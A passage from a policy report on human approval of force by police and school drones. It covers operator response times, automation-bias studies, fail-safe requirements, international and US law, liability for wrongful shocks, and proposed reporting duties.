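| Understand it | 2 s | 7 to 20 s for the layout of traffic, about 8 s for hidden hazards |
| Decide | 1 s | No close equivalent |
| Send the command | 0.3 s | 0.08 to 0.3 s on average |

If an operator takes 8 seconds to understand the scene and 1 second to decide, and the signal is delayed by 0.15 seconds each way, the total response time is 9.3 seconds. The delay comes from company replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), and the time to understand a scene comes from *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021). An operator might need less time if a man is plainly shooting at people, and more if two people are struggling over a knife.

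*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites a more optimistic analysis, in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from a self-driving car. Adding the two link delays brings this to 3.02 seconds, just too late for the three-second veto. The average also covers only the time until a driver deliberately steers or brakes, which may be before the driver has understood much. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers took far longer than average, so a countdown based on the mean would be too short for slower operators.

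A short countdown can speed up people's responses without improving them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises research finding that drivers taking over from an automated car reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, reacted most safely with seven, and understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

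Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this minimum, which is little more than half the 9.3-second estimate. The organisation also describes a Patriot missile operator who had less than ten seconds between the detection and destruction of a friendly Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq. It says the operator was nominally in control but functioned as a witness.

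### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Even with enough time, a person may accept the software's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In one 2020 experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group. None of the participants without AI advice chose person C, but 35% of those told that an AI had identified C did.

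Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's AI knowledge questions correctly, so the study included few real experts.

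In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials where an AI had contradicted the participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public group.

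These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task beforehand, answering 77% of practice questions correctly compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust for the three years between the surveys.

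Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In an armed system, rejecting correct advice to fire delays or prevents a justified shot, while accepting incorrect advice to fire injures someone who should have been left alone.

The results were much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile.

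The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Kahn's participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide in the easier trials, while Holbrook's had only an uncertain memory. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it to begin with. An approver who gets only a still picture and a threat score is closer to Holbrook's participants, which is a strong reason to show approvers the live scene.

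Most of this evidence comes from volunteers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. When experts did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Police officers might therefore show less bias than online volunteers, although few would approve drone shots often enough to become expert at it.

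### What helps a person disagree

The most common remedy is to withhold the recommendation until the person has made a judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it first, followed by requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, limiting workload and auditing a sample of agreements. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which people overrelied on AI less when measures made them think first.

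Having approvers judge before they see the software's recommendation isn't enough by itself. Participants in both the aircraft and the missile experiments committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. A stronger rule would let a warning from the software block a shot the approver had decided to take, but would not let an alarm reverse a decision not to fire. That decision would stand until the person on the screen did something new. The drawback is that a correct alarm couldn't change the decision when the approver had missed a real threat.

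Simple explanations are a weaker remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they make people check the output independently. Removing the software for a shift may not restore independent judgment either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

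The wording of an alert matters because expectations affect what people see. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies, mostly of officers and trainees. Stress made people more likely to expect a threat, and some fired on that expectation before they had looked properly. An alert should therefore direct the approver to a camera without using the word "gunman". The review also found that training made people faster but barely improved experienced officers' accuracy. A supplier who advertises trained approvers should therefore report their errors as well as their speed.

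*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An interface that needs one tap to approve and a written form to refuse would therefore produce too many approvals. Refusal should take no action, and approval should require the person to say aloud what the target is doing. "He's swinging the knife at her" takes about two seconds to say and gives reviewers a statement to compare with the video.

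### One operator, several machines

Suppliers will want each operator to supervise several machines because staff are expensive. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which presents a system for commanding groups of drones, states the usual limit: it depends on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long it then takes to deal with. Researchers call the resulting number "fan-out", a measure described in *FleetScape* (2026). In its simplest form,

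fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time,

where activity time is how long a machine works on one instruction and interaction time is how long the operator spends giving it. If a patrol drone works for 60 seconds on an instruction that takes 10 seconds to give, one operator can manage six. A drone pointing a weapon at someone needs attention the whole time, so its fan-out is one.

Robotaxis show that one remote worker can support many machines if they seldom need help. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the agents only answer requests and don't monitor the cars continuously. A car can usually wait at the roadside for an answer, but a system deciding whether to use force on a frightened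 man with a knife may not have time to wait, because he may move.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, though that person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. It also notes that US civil rules allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Allowing more drones per pilot when the drones are armed would be odd.

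Supervision gets harder when the number of machines being watched changes suddenly. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 online volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and had to report the colour of one that vanished. Adding or removing two to four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight lowered it in every comparison. Even after small reductions, people reported a higher workload than usual. The study was small and involved no decisions about force, but an alarm that presents an idle operator with a dozen camera views would cause a similar sudden increase in how much they have to watch.

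Simultaneous requests are another reason to prefer approval to a veto. If two drones request a decision at once and the operator needs 9.3 seconds for each, the operator finishes the second after 18.6 seconds. The second drone waits if it needs approval, but if both requests start ten-second veto countdowns, it fires before the operator has finished reviewing its request.

Nearly all alarms about a rare event are false, so an approver who has refused them for years may refuse a real one out of habit. When software is usually right, an approver may instead approve its mistakes out of habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

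A department can measure both kinds of error by mixing staged scenes into the approver's normal work, with the weapon physically disconnected. If an approver sees 200 scenes in which the software is wrong and never approves a shot, the approver's true rate of wrong approvals is probably below 1.5%, by the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. An approver who suspects a drill may approve carelessly, so the department has to treat a wrong approval in a drill as a serious failure.

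### What the specification should require

A buyer can test each of the main requirements before anyone connects a live weapon:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A named person approves force after seeing the live scene without software markings | Show scenes the software misjudges and count the approvals |
| A lost link prevents firing and ends any shock in progress | Cut the link before and during a discharge into a dummy |
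| Each further shock needs a new approval | Hold down the approval button and check that only one shock follows |
| Signs of surrender lock the weapon | Have actors drop a knife, lie down, raise one hand or call out |
| A second person can stop the system | Press the stop at random moments and time the result |
| The system logs every approval and refusal | Ask an outsider to reconstruct ten decisions from the log |

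The approver has to be one identifiable person, because members of a team can each assume that someone else has checked. The approver should see the scene live, with sound where possible, and be able to speak to people in the room. Otherwise the approver can't get the kind of information that the officers in the kitchen got from the sister.

Nobody can send a stop command over a broken connection, so the weapon has to detect the lost link itself. For example, the control room could send a signal ten times a second, and the weapon could lock if none arrived for half a second. During a shock at 22 pulses a second, that delay would allow 11 more pulses. When the connection returned, the weapon would stay locked until someone gave a new approval.

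A slow link can be as dangerous as a broken one. A man running at 5 metres a second covers 2.5 metres in half a second, the longest delay any company reported to Markey's office. The system should therefore reject an approval if the picture on the approver's screen was too old at the time. It should also cancel the shot if the man drops his knife while the command is on its way.

Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote operator in time. A drone needs an equivalent that doesn't endanger people, since one that landed in a doorway could block their escape. An attacker could trigger this fallback by jamming the link, but that would leave everyone roughly where they would have been without the drone. If the drone instead fired on its own when it lost the link, anyone with a jammer could remove human supervision.

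Requiring a new approval for each shock ends the repeat-shock loop, provided the approver looks at the man's hand and doesn't just read "knife still held". The pause also gives the man several seconds to regain control of his hand and let go of the knife. He may instead use that time to get up and attack, in which case the approver would judge the next shock on that new conduct.

There is little research on surrender recognition. Human Flag, a self-published proposal about military systems, argues that it may be the only safeguard fast enough to work when decisions happen too quickly for people. Where a human must approve the use of force, surrender recognition has the smaller role of locking the weapon if someone gives up after approval. The software should accept doubtful signs of surrender, because a false detection only means asking for approval again, while a missed one means shocking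 a person who has given up. It also must not require raised hands, because some people can't raise them.

The second person should preferably be at the scene, because two people watching the same video in a control room are likely to make the same mistake, and neither can see behind the camera. The second person's stop button must act directly on the weapon rather than send a message, because people can miss messages, as the principal did at Kenwood High School. An attacker could misuse a button that anyone can reach, so a school might give it to a few named staff. Anyone who holds it should be able to use it without asking permission.

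Logs can reveal approvals made without real judgment. If understanding a scene usually takes about eight seconds, a series of approvals within two seconds of the first picture deserves investigation. Refusals should be logged in the same detail, because those records show which false alarms the software keeps raising and whether managers pressure approvers who often refuse.

### Who may lift a hard limit

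People can also override a system by unlocking a weapon that a hard limit has blocked, which is dangerous if they misjudge the situation, as a robotaxi incident shows. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

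The car acted correctly until a human agent gave it dangerous advice, which it followed. All seven companies in the Senate investigation, including Waymo, said their software would ignore such advice. The investigators have not yet established why the agent gave the wrong advice.

A department should therefore let people lift a limit only to save a life, and should never let them lift the limit that applies when sensors are uncertain or the ban on aiming at the head. Whether they may lift the bystander limit is harder to decide. In the earlier case of a man strangling a woman on a balcony, a supervisor could reasonably lift both the bystander and height limits if the woman is the only bystander and the sensors can clearly tell her from the man.

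The approver may ask for a limit to be lifted, but a second officer with the authority to order potentially deadly force should decide. If both officers watch the scene from the start, this needn't double the decision time. The permission should cover one limit, one person and one shot, and expire within seconds. The shot would still need ordinary approval. Supplier staff shouldn't be able to lift limits, and a police chief shouldn't be able to waive them in advance, since a standing waiver would remove the safeguard before anyone had seen the person it protects. If officers keep lifting the same limit, the department should openly review that limit.

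### When approval seems too slow

A system that waits for human approval can't respond before someone with a gun already in hand can fire. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, on training police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. A 9.3-second approval takes about 25 times as long as either.

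An autonomous Taser would hardly do better. With the processing and flight times from the earlier Taser 10 example, its probes would arrive after about 370 milliseconds. To hit the suspect first, the system would have to fire before the suspect raised the gun. That would mean acting on a prediction, the kind of decision that most needs a human check.

The objection is stronger for an attack that lasts minutes, because every second of delay could lead to a death. But much of the approval time can overlap with the drone's flight. If the approver can watch the school's cameras from the moment of the alarm, 9.3 seconds fits within the school drones' 15-second target. In the meantime, the drone can sound a siren or release smoke, since neither requires certainty about who the attacker is.

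Some military writers doubt that individual approvals are worth having. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the machine has, can't reliably correct its decisions. It favors control through design, with people watching for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This is a good argument against a three-second veto, but a weaker one against an approver who can talk to a teacher, hear the suspect and take longer when the scene is unclear. Monitoring the whole system is also useful, but it reveals a pattern of errors only after several people have been hurt.

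An article in War on the Rocks argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, safety can't be the reason to keep one. That is true, and a supplier could try to show that its weapon does work better alone by staging attacks and false alarms, then counting both the people the delay would have harmed and the people the approver would have spared. No such comparison exists for a less-lethal weapon. Requiring approval will probably lead to somebody's death eventually, in an attack where the software was right and the approver was still looking. But in the earlier example of a school with a very good detector, an automatic trigger would have fired by mistake 612 times for each real attack in which it saved the seconds approval takes.

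## Checking what the law allows and who is responsible

Use-of-force rules govern each shot, but a buyer also has to find out whether the law permits the weapon itself. If the state forbids arming drones, having a person carefully approve each shot does not make the weapon legal. The buyer also needs to know who will be responsible for a shot that nobody chose to fire, because most legal claims about police force assume that somebody chose to use it.

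### Whether the weapon itself could be unlawful

In his 2014 report to the UN General Assembly, Heyns called for serious consideration of whether unmanned police systems, particularly autonomous ones, are lawful weapons at all, even when they use less-lethal force. If they are not, every use of them would be unlawful, however careful.

Heyns based his argument on the difference between policing and war. Unlike soldiers fighting an enemy, police officers owe protection to everyone they face, including a man with a knife, so they have a much stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances and intentions before using force. Heyns questioned whether a machine could understand intentions well enough to do this. He added that unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone, and that people may experience force from a machine as an insult. Mine workers on strike, for example, could easily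 see even a less-lethal robot as "less than human treatment".

He later concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He accepted automation under meaningful human control but argued that people who gain more control over force through technology should also carry more responsibility for it.

The duty to consider the individual is the strongest part of this argument. The tear gas system that fires when someone crosses a line never meets this duty, because it detects only where the person is. The point about capture is weaker, since a Taser drone could hold someone briefly while officers close in. The point about intentions is partly a prediction that better software could prove wrong. Anyone who relies on it has to say whether a machine that judged people's intentions as well as an officer does would be lawful. Heyns's argument from dignity suggests that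 it would not.

### Where the UN talks stand

No treaty will settle these questions soon. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The Associated Press reports that their conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules.

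Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that during the last night Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the text, and that by 3:30 a.m. the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone too. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wire report gives the same outcome. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a binding text again in 2028.

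Even a binding treaty would probably not cover a police Taser drone, for two reasons. The convention deals with armed conflict, and its amended first article excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The definition the experts adopted in September is also limited to systems capable of killing. Twelve years earlier, Heyns had written that the word "lethal" unduly restricted the discussion and left out less-lethal uses in policing.

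In one respect, though, the definition may have become broader. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required a weapon's parts to be functionally integrated, while the final version requires only that they operate together. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside the old wording because the battery can fire without it, but the new wording may cover it. The chair of the talks, however, thought the two versions meant the same thing.

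A school has a similar arrangement if one company's gun detector alerts another company's drone. Nobody will apply the UN wording to a school, but a buyer should still test the detector and the drone together, because a supplier who sells only alerts may never have considered what happens when an alert launches a weapon.

Some of the controls in the December 2025 draft text from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) would suit policing well. These include limits on the area, duration and number of engagements, and a ban on systems that significantly change their own mission without human intervention. The text also called for states to restrict the weapons to military objects. Police have no military targets, and everyone they meet is a civilian, so policing would need entirely new rules on targets.

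Human rights law covers policing. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that this law applies to autonomous weapons. The resolution creates no new duties, and police forces still have to work out what the existing ones mean for drones.

### The Pentagon's directive and the EU's AI Act

The US military's directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) covers both lethal and non-lethal systems. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radar, but not a drone that shocks people. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so a police force could buy a weapon that the army would have to submit for this review.

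The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but not police systems. Using force is not on its list of high-risk police uses, which includes judging the reliability of evidence and assessing someone's risk of offending. An armed robot might still count as high-risk if its software infers intentions from a person's face or body, because the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it to include inferring intentions.

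Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a supplier must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can override or stop it and is aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require approval before each shot, so a weapon that fires unless a person vetoes the shot might comply. The automatic tear gas system, the most autonomous device in this account, probably falls outside the Act because software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI under it.

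### American state and city rules

A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon", meaning one that can readily cause death or serious injury, unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. The injury records suggest that a Taser could meet this definition, though the case that pepper gel does is weaker. A buyer should ask the supplier for the authorisation or for a written explanation of why the drone doesn't need one.

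State law varies more. In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, says that fewer than half the states have policies on police drones. Several have tried to restrict armed ones:

| Place | What happened | Effect on less-lethal weapons |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | The state banned lethal weapons on police drones | The ban doesn't cover Tasers, tear gas or rubber rounds |
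| San Francisco, 2022 | Supervisors backed lethal police robots, then banned them after protests | The ban concerned lethal force |
| Massachusetts, 2023–24 | A bill against armed robots failed | No new limit |
| California, 2024 | The governor vetoed a similar bill | No new limit |
| New York, a later bill | Legislators proposed a ban on armed police robots and others that might injure people | The bill would forbid them |

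North Dakota's law began as a bill to ban all weapons on drones. Legislators narrowed it after a police association objected, and the resulting law does not rule out armed drones. Boston Dynamics, whose robot dogs many police departments use, was an unusual supporter of the Massachusetts bill.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, explained the veto by saying that police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". This supports remote control but not autonomous force. A bill that banned only autonomous force would still allow the use he described.

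Legislators also have to decide what counts as a weapon. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to fill a room with tear gas. When the suspect ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. A ban on attaching weapons would cover the gas but might not cover the pinning, or a school drone that rams people. The New York bill's wording, "may potentially cause injury", covers both but could also cover a heavy patrol robot that someone trips over.

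A ban on "autonomous robots" has a different weakness. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari) explains that a person may steer a robot in one situation and let the same robot patrol unsupervised in another. The law should therefore regulate what a robot does, for example by forbidding any robot to use force without a person's approval, whatever mode it is in.

Florida and Georgia, by contrast, are paying for school drones. Funding alone does not settle who may order a drone to spray a student. Until a statute or written agreement does, the school should assume that a court will decide.

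### One wrongful shock and five possible defendants

Suppose an armed police drone is searching a school corridor after an alarm. A father who has come to collect his daughter raises his phone to call her. The software classifies the phone as a knife, and the drone fires its Taser. He falls and fractures his skull. Nobody decided to shock him, though a deputy had switched the system on, a supervisor had a stop button, the police department had set the firing threshold, the school had agreed to house the drone, and a company had built it.

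In the United States he would probably sue under Section 1983, the federal statute for suing officials who violate constitutional rights. He would first have to show that the shock was a seizure. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a seizure requires "means intentionally applied". The Court explained that if a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, the passer-by may have a negligence claim but has not been seized. In Brower's case, police had allegedly put a lorry across the road behind a bend, and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. That would be a seizure, because the police put the lorry there to stop him.

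The drone resembles the lorry in the roadblock more than the car with the slipped brake. The department put it in the corridor to stop people its software selected, and under *Brower* police can seize someone even if they stop the wrong person. But if the drone was meant to wait for approval and a faulty update made it fire by itself, the case looks more like the slipped brake, and the constitutional claim could fail against everyone. Requiring approval makes wrongful shocks rarer, but it may also make this claim harder to win when the approval system breaks.

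#### The deputy and the supervisor

The deputy is responsible only for switching the system on. Relying on department-approved equipment will usually look reasonable, and qualified immunity would probably protect the deputy even if it didn't, since no earlier case involves such a weapon. The father has a better chance if the deputy knew that the drone had already mistaken phones for knives.

Section 1983 doesn't make supervisors liable just because they are in charge. Courts can hold an officer responsible for failing to stop a colleague's excessive force, but only if the officer had a realistic chance to step in. A supervisor who had one second to act but needed about nine had no realistic chance. A short veto period would therefore put a named person in control while giving the father little chance of holding that person liable. That might change if the drone shocked him again while the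 supervisor watched.

#### The police department

Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a local government is liable for its own policies and customs, but not automatically for everything its employees do. This rule helps the father more than it would after an ordinary police shooting, because the firing threshold is a written policy and the drone carried it out exactly. Local governments also can't claim qualified immunity.

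The department would reply that its policy was to shock attackers and that the software made a mistake. The father would then have to show deliberate indifference, meaning that the department ignored a known or obvious risk. The log of a silent trial could prove this if it showed the drone repeatedly "firing" at people with phones. A department that never ran such a trial would have less evidence to hand over, but the father could argue that arming an untested system was an obvious risk.

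He could also sue under state law for negligence, which doesn't require intent. However, many states protect public bodies from claims about discretionary decisions, such as what equipment to buy, and cap damages.

#### The school

A public school district can face the same kinds of claim, and how well it can defend itself depends on what it controlled. A district that only provided space for the boxes has a better defence than one whose staff raised the alarm or whose officer signed a standing permission to use force.

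If a company's own pilots fly the drones, a court may treat them as acting for the government. The pilots might then have less protection from lawsuits than police officers do, because in 1997 the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards employed by a private prison company. In 2025 Mithril's lawyers had not yet settled who would be responsible. Schools should not accept delivery until they have the answer in writing.

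#### The manufacturer

Product liability is probably the father's best legal claim, because he doesn't have to show that anyone intended to shock him. He could argue that this drone differed from its design, that the design was defective, or that the company failed to warn its buyers.

A Taser manufacturer has been held liable for failure to warn before. Darryl Turner, 17, died in Charlotte, North Carolina, after an officer held a Taser's trigger down for 37 seconds. In *Fontenot v. TASER International* (2013), the Fourth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the company had negligently failed to warn users about the danger to the heart. The company was liable even though the officer had chosen to keep firing, but the court ordered a new decision on the damages.

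To win a design claim in many states, the claimant must prove that a safer design was practical. An approval step or a separate lockout program would be a good candidate. The company could respond that the department had lowered the threshold, or that software is not a product, a question on which American courts have differed. EFF also expects companies to withhold evidence by calling it a trade secret. Claims will soon be easier in Europe because a new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

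#### Liability without fault

Even if everyone agrees that the father's injury was a mistake, he may have no claim that is sure to succeed. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests strict civil liability for errors with lethal force by autonomous police devices, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The father survived, so this proposal wouldn't help him. Sinclair would allow autonomous devices to use less-lethal weapons more readily than any others, so the rule leaves out most of the people the devices would hurt.

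Extending it to every wrongful shock would change what a buyer has to pay for. If the system at the earlier school fired at each of its 61 false alarms a year, and each victim received $20,000, the annual bill would be $1.22 million. The bill would be zero if the victims had to prove negligence and a court found each error reasonable. The buyer can create much the same incentive without waiting for legislation by requiring the supplier to pay for every shock that the department's review finds unjustified.

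### Whether to ban armed police robots

EFF wants to ban all armed police robots, whether a person or software controls them and whether or not the weapon is lethal. It argues mainly that police tools spread to new uses. Devices that imitate mobile phone masts were first developed for foreign battlefields, but later helped American police catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. EFF also warns that hackers could take over an armed robot and that armed drones would keep people away from protests. It would not make an exception even for cases like Dallas in 2016, when police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had killed five officers.

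The phone example involves surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons. The Taser's history is better evidence for EFF's argument, because officers used Tasers on Bryan and Armstrong, neither of whom was attacking anyone.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has taken a somewhat narrower position. *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (Stanley, 2016) accepted that remote force might be appropriate in extraordinary cases like Dallas, but only against imminent threats to life. The ACLU also supported a ban on armed police drones, which are easier to send far from their operators than ground robots are. Stanley expected officers to overuse less-lethal weapons more than lethal ones because they would think less was at stake. He wrote that the country was "far from ready to contemplate" fully autonomous force.

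The Policing Project supports a moratorium on robot force. Isaacs told Governing that there might someday be a suitable case for it, but that the evidence is still lacking. The project's proposed rules would allow robots to touch people only in limited circumstances, such as a rescue.

Sinclair is the most permissive of the four. He proposes less autonomy as weapons become more lethal. A remote-controlled or semi-autonomous device with a human partner could use force, even deadly force, when reasonable. An autonomous device could probably use less-lethal weapons alongside a human, but police should not arm it with weapons made only to kill. A partner on the scene could talk to the suspect and notice what the camera missed. But working with a human doesn't necessarily mean that the human approves each shot, and unless approval is required, the partner may only watch.

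These positions partly depend on whether rules can confine a weapon to rare emergencies. If so, a ban prevents some rescues for little benefit, but otherwise police will end up using the weapon far more widely than an emergency-only rule intends. EFF adds that taking a technology away from police is much harder than preventing its purchase. San Francisco's supervisors changed their minds within days, before the police had used the new power, so their reversal doesn't refute this.

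The four proposals differ less on autonomous force. Three would not allow it now, and Sinclair's would allow it only with a human partner. A buyer who wants a weapon that fires without approval would have to go beyond even Sinclair's proposal, or at least rely on its loosest reading.

### What operators should have to report

Heyns argued that better technology brings greater duties of monitoring and accountability, because it gives police more ability to record what they do. An armed drone can log almost everything, so its operator has little excuse for records as poor as those on Tasers. A reporting law should require at least these items:

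| What to report | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Every activation, including those without force | A denominator for injury rates |
| Warnings, aiming, blocked shots and firings, counted separately | Comparisons between departments that define "use" differently |
| Software version, settings and mode of control | Detection of errors that follow an update |
| Who approved force, what they saw and how long they took | Detection of approvals without real judgment |
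| Distance, body part and every weapon used on the person | Separation of one weapon's injuries from another's |
| A medical examination that day and a follow-up later | Detection of injuries that officers can't see |
| Harm to bystanders and people hit by mistake | A count of victims whom arrest records leave out |

American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, but the reports don't include the total miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

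The duty to report should depend on what happened to the person, not on anyone's opinion of the cause. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death, but only if the system directly or indirectly led to the harm. People can disagree widely about the cause, as they have over Taser deaths. A better rule would cover every death or hospital admission within, say, a week of the encounter, and let independent doctors judge the cause later.

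A common format would also produce answers sooner. Northamptonshire Police alone would need about 57 years to reach 3,000 firings. Fifty-seven such forces could reach that number in one year by pooling their records, provided they all used the same weapon and firing rule.

Voluntary reporting probably won't work, because an honest report can become evidence of deliberate indifference in the next lawsuit. The law should make reporting compulsory and require the raw logs to go directly to an independent body, before the department or the supplier can edit them. Heyns proposed panels free of commercial and police interests to test new weapons, and the same panels could hold this data. They should also have the power to suspend a software version everywhere as soon as reports from several places show the same error.
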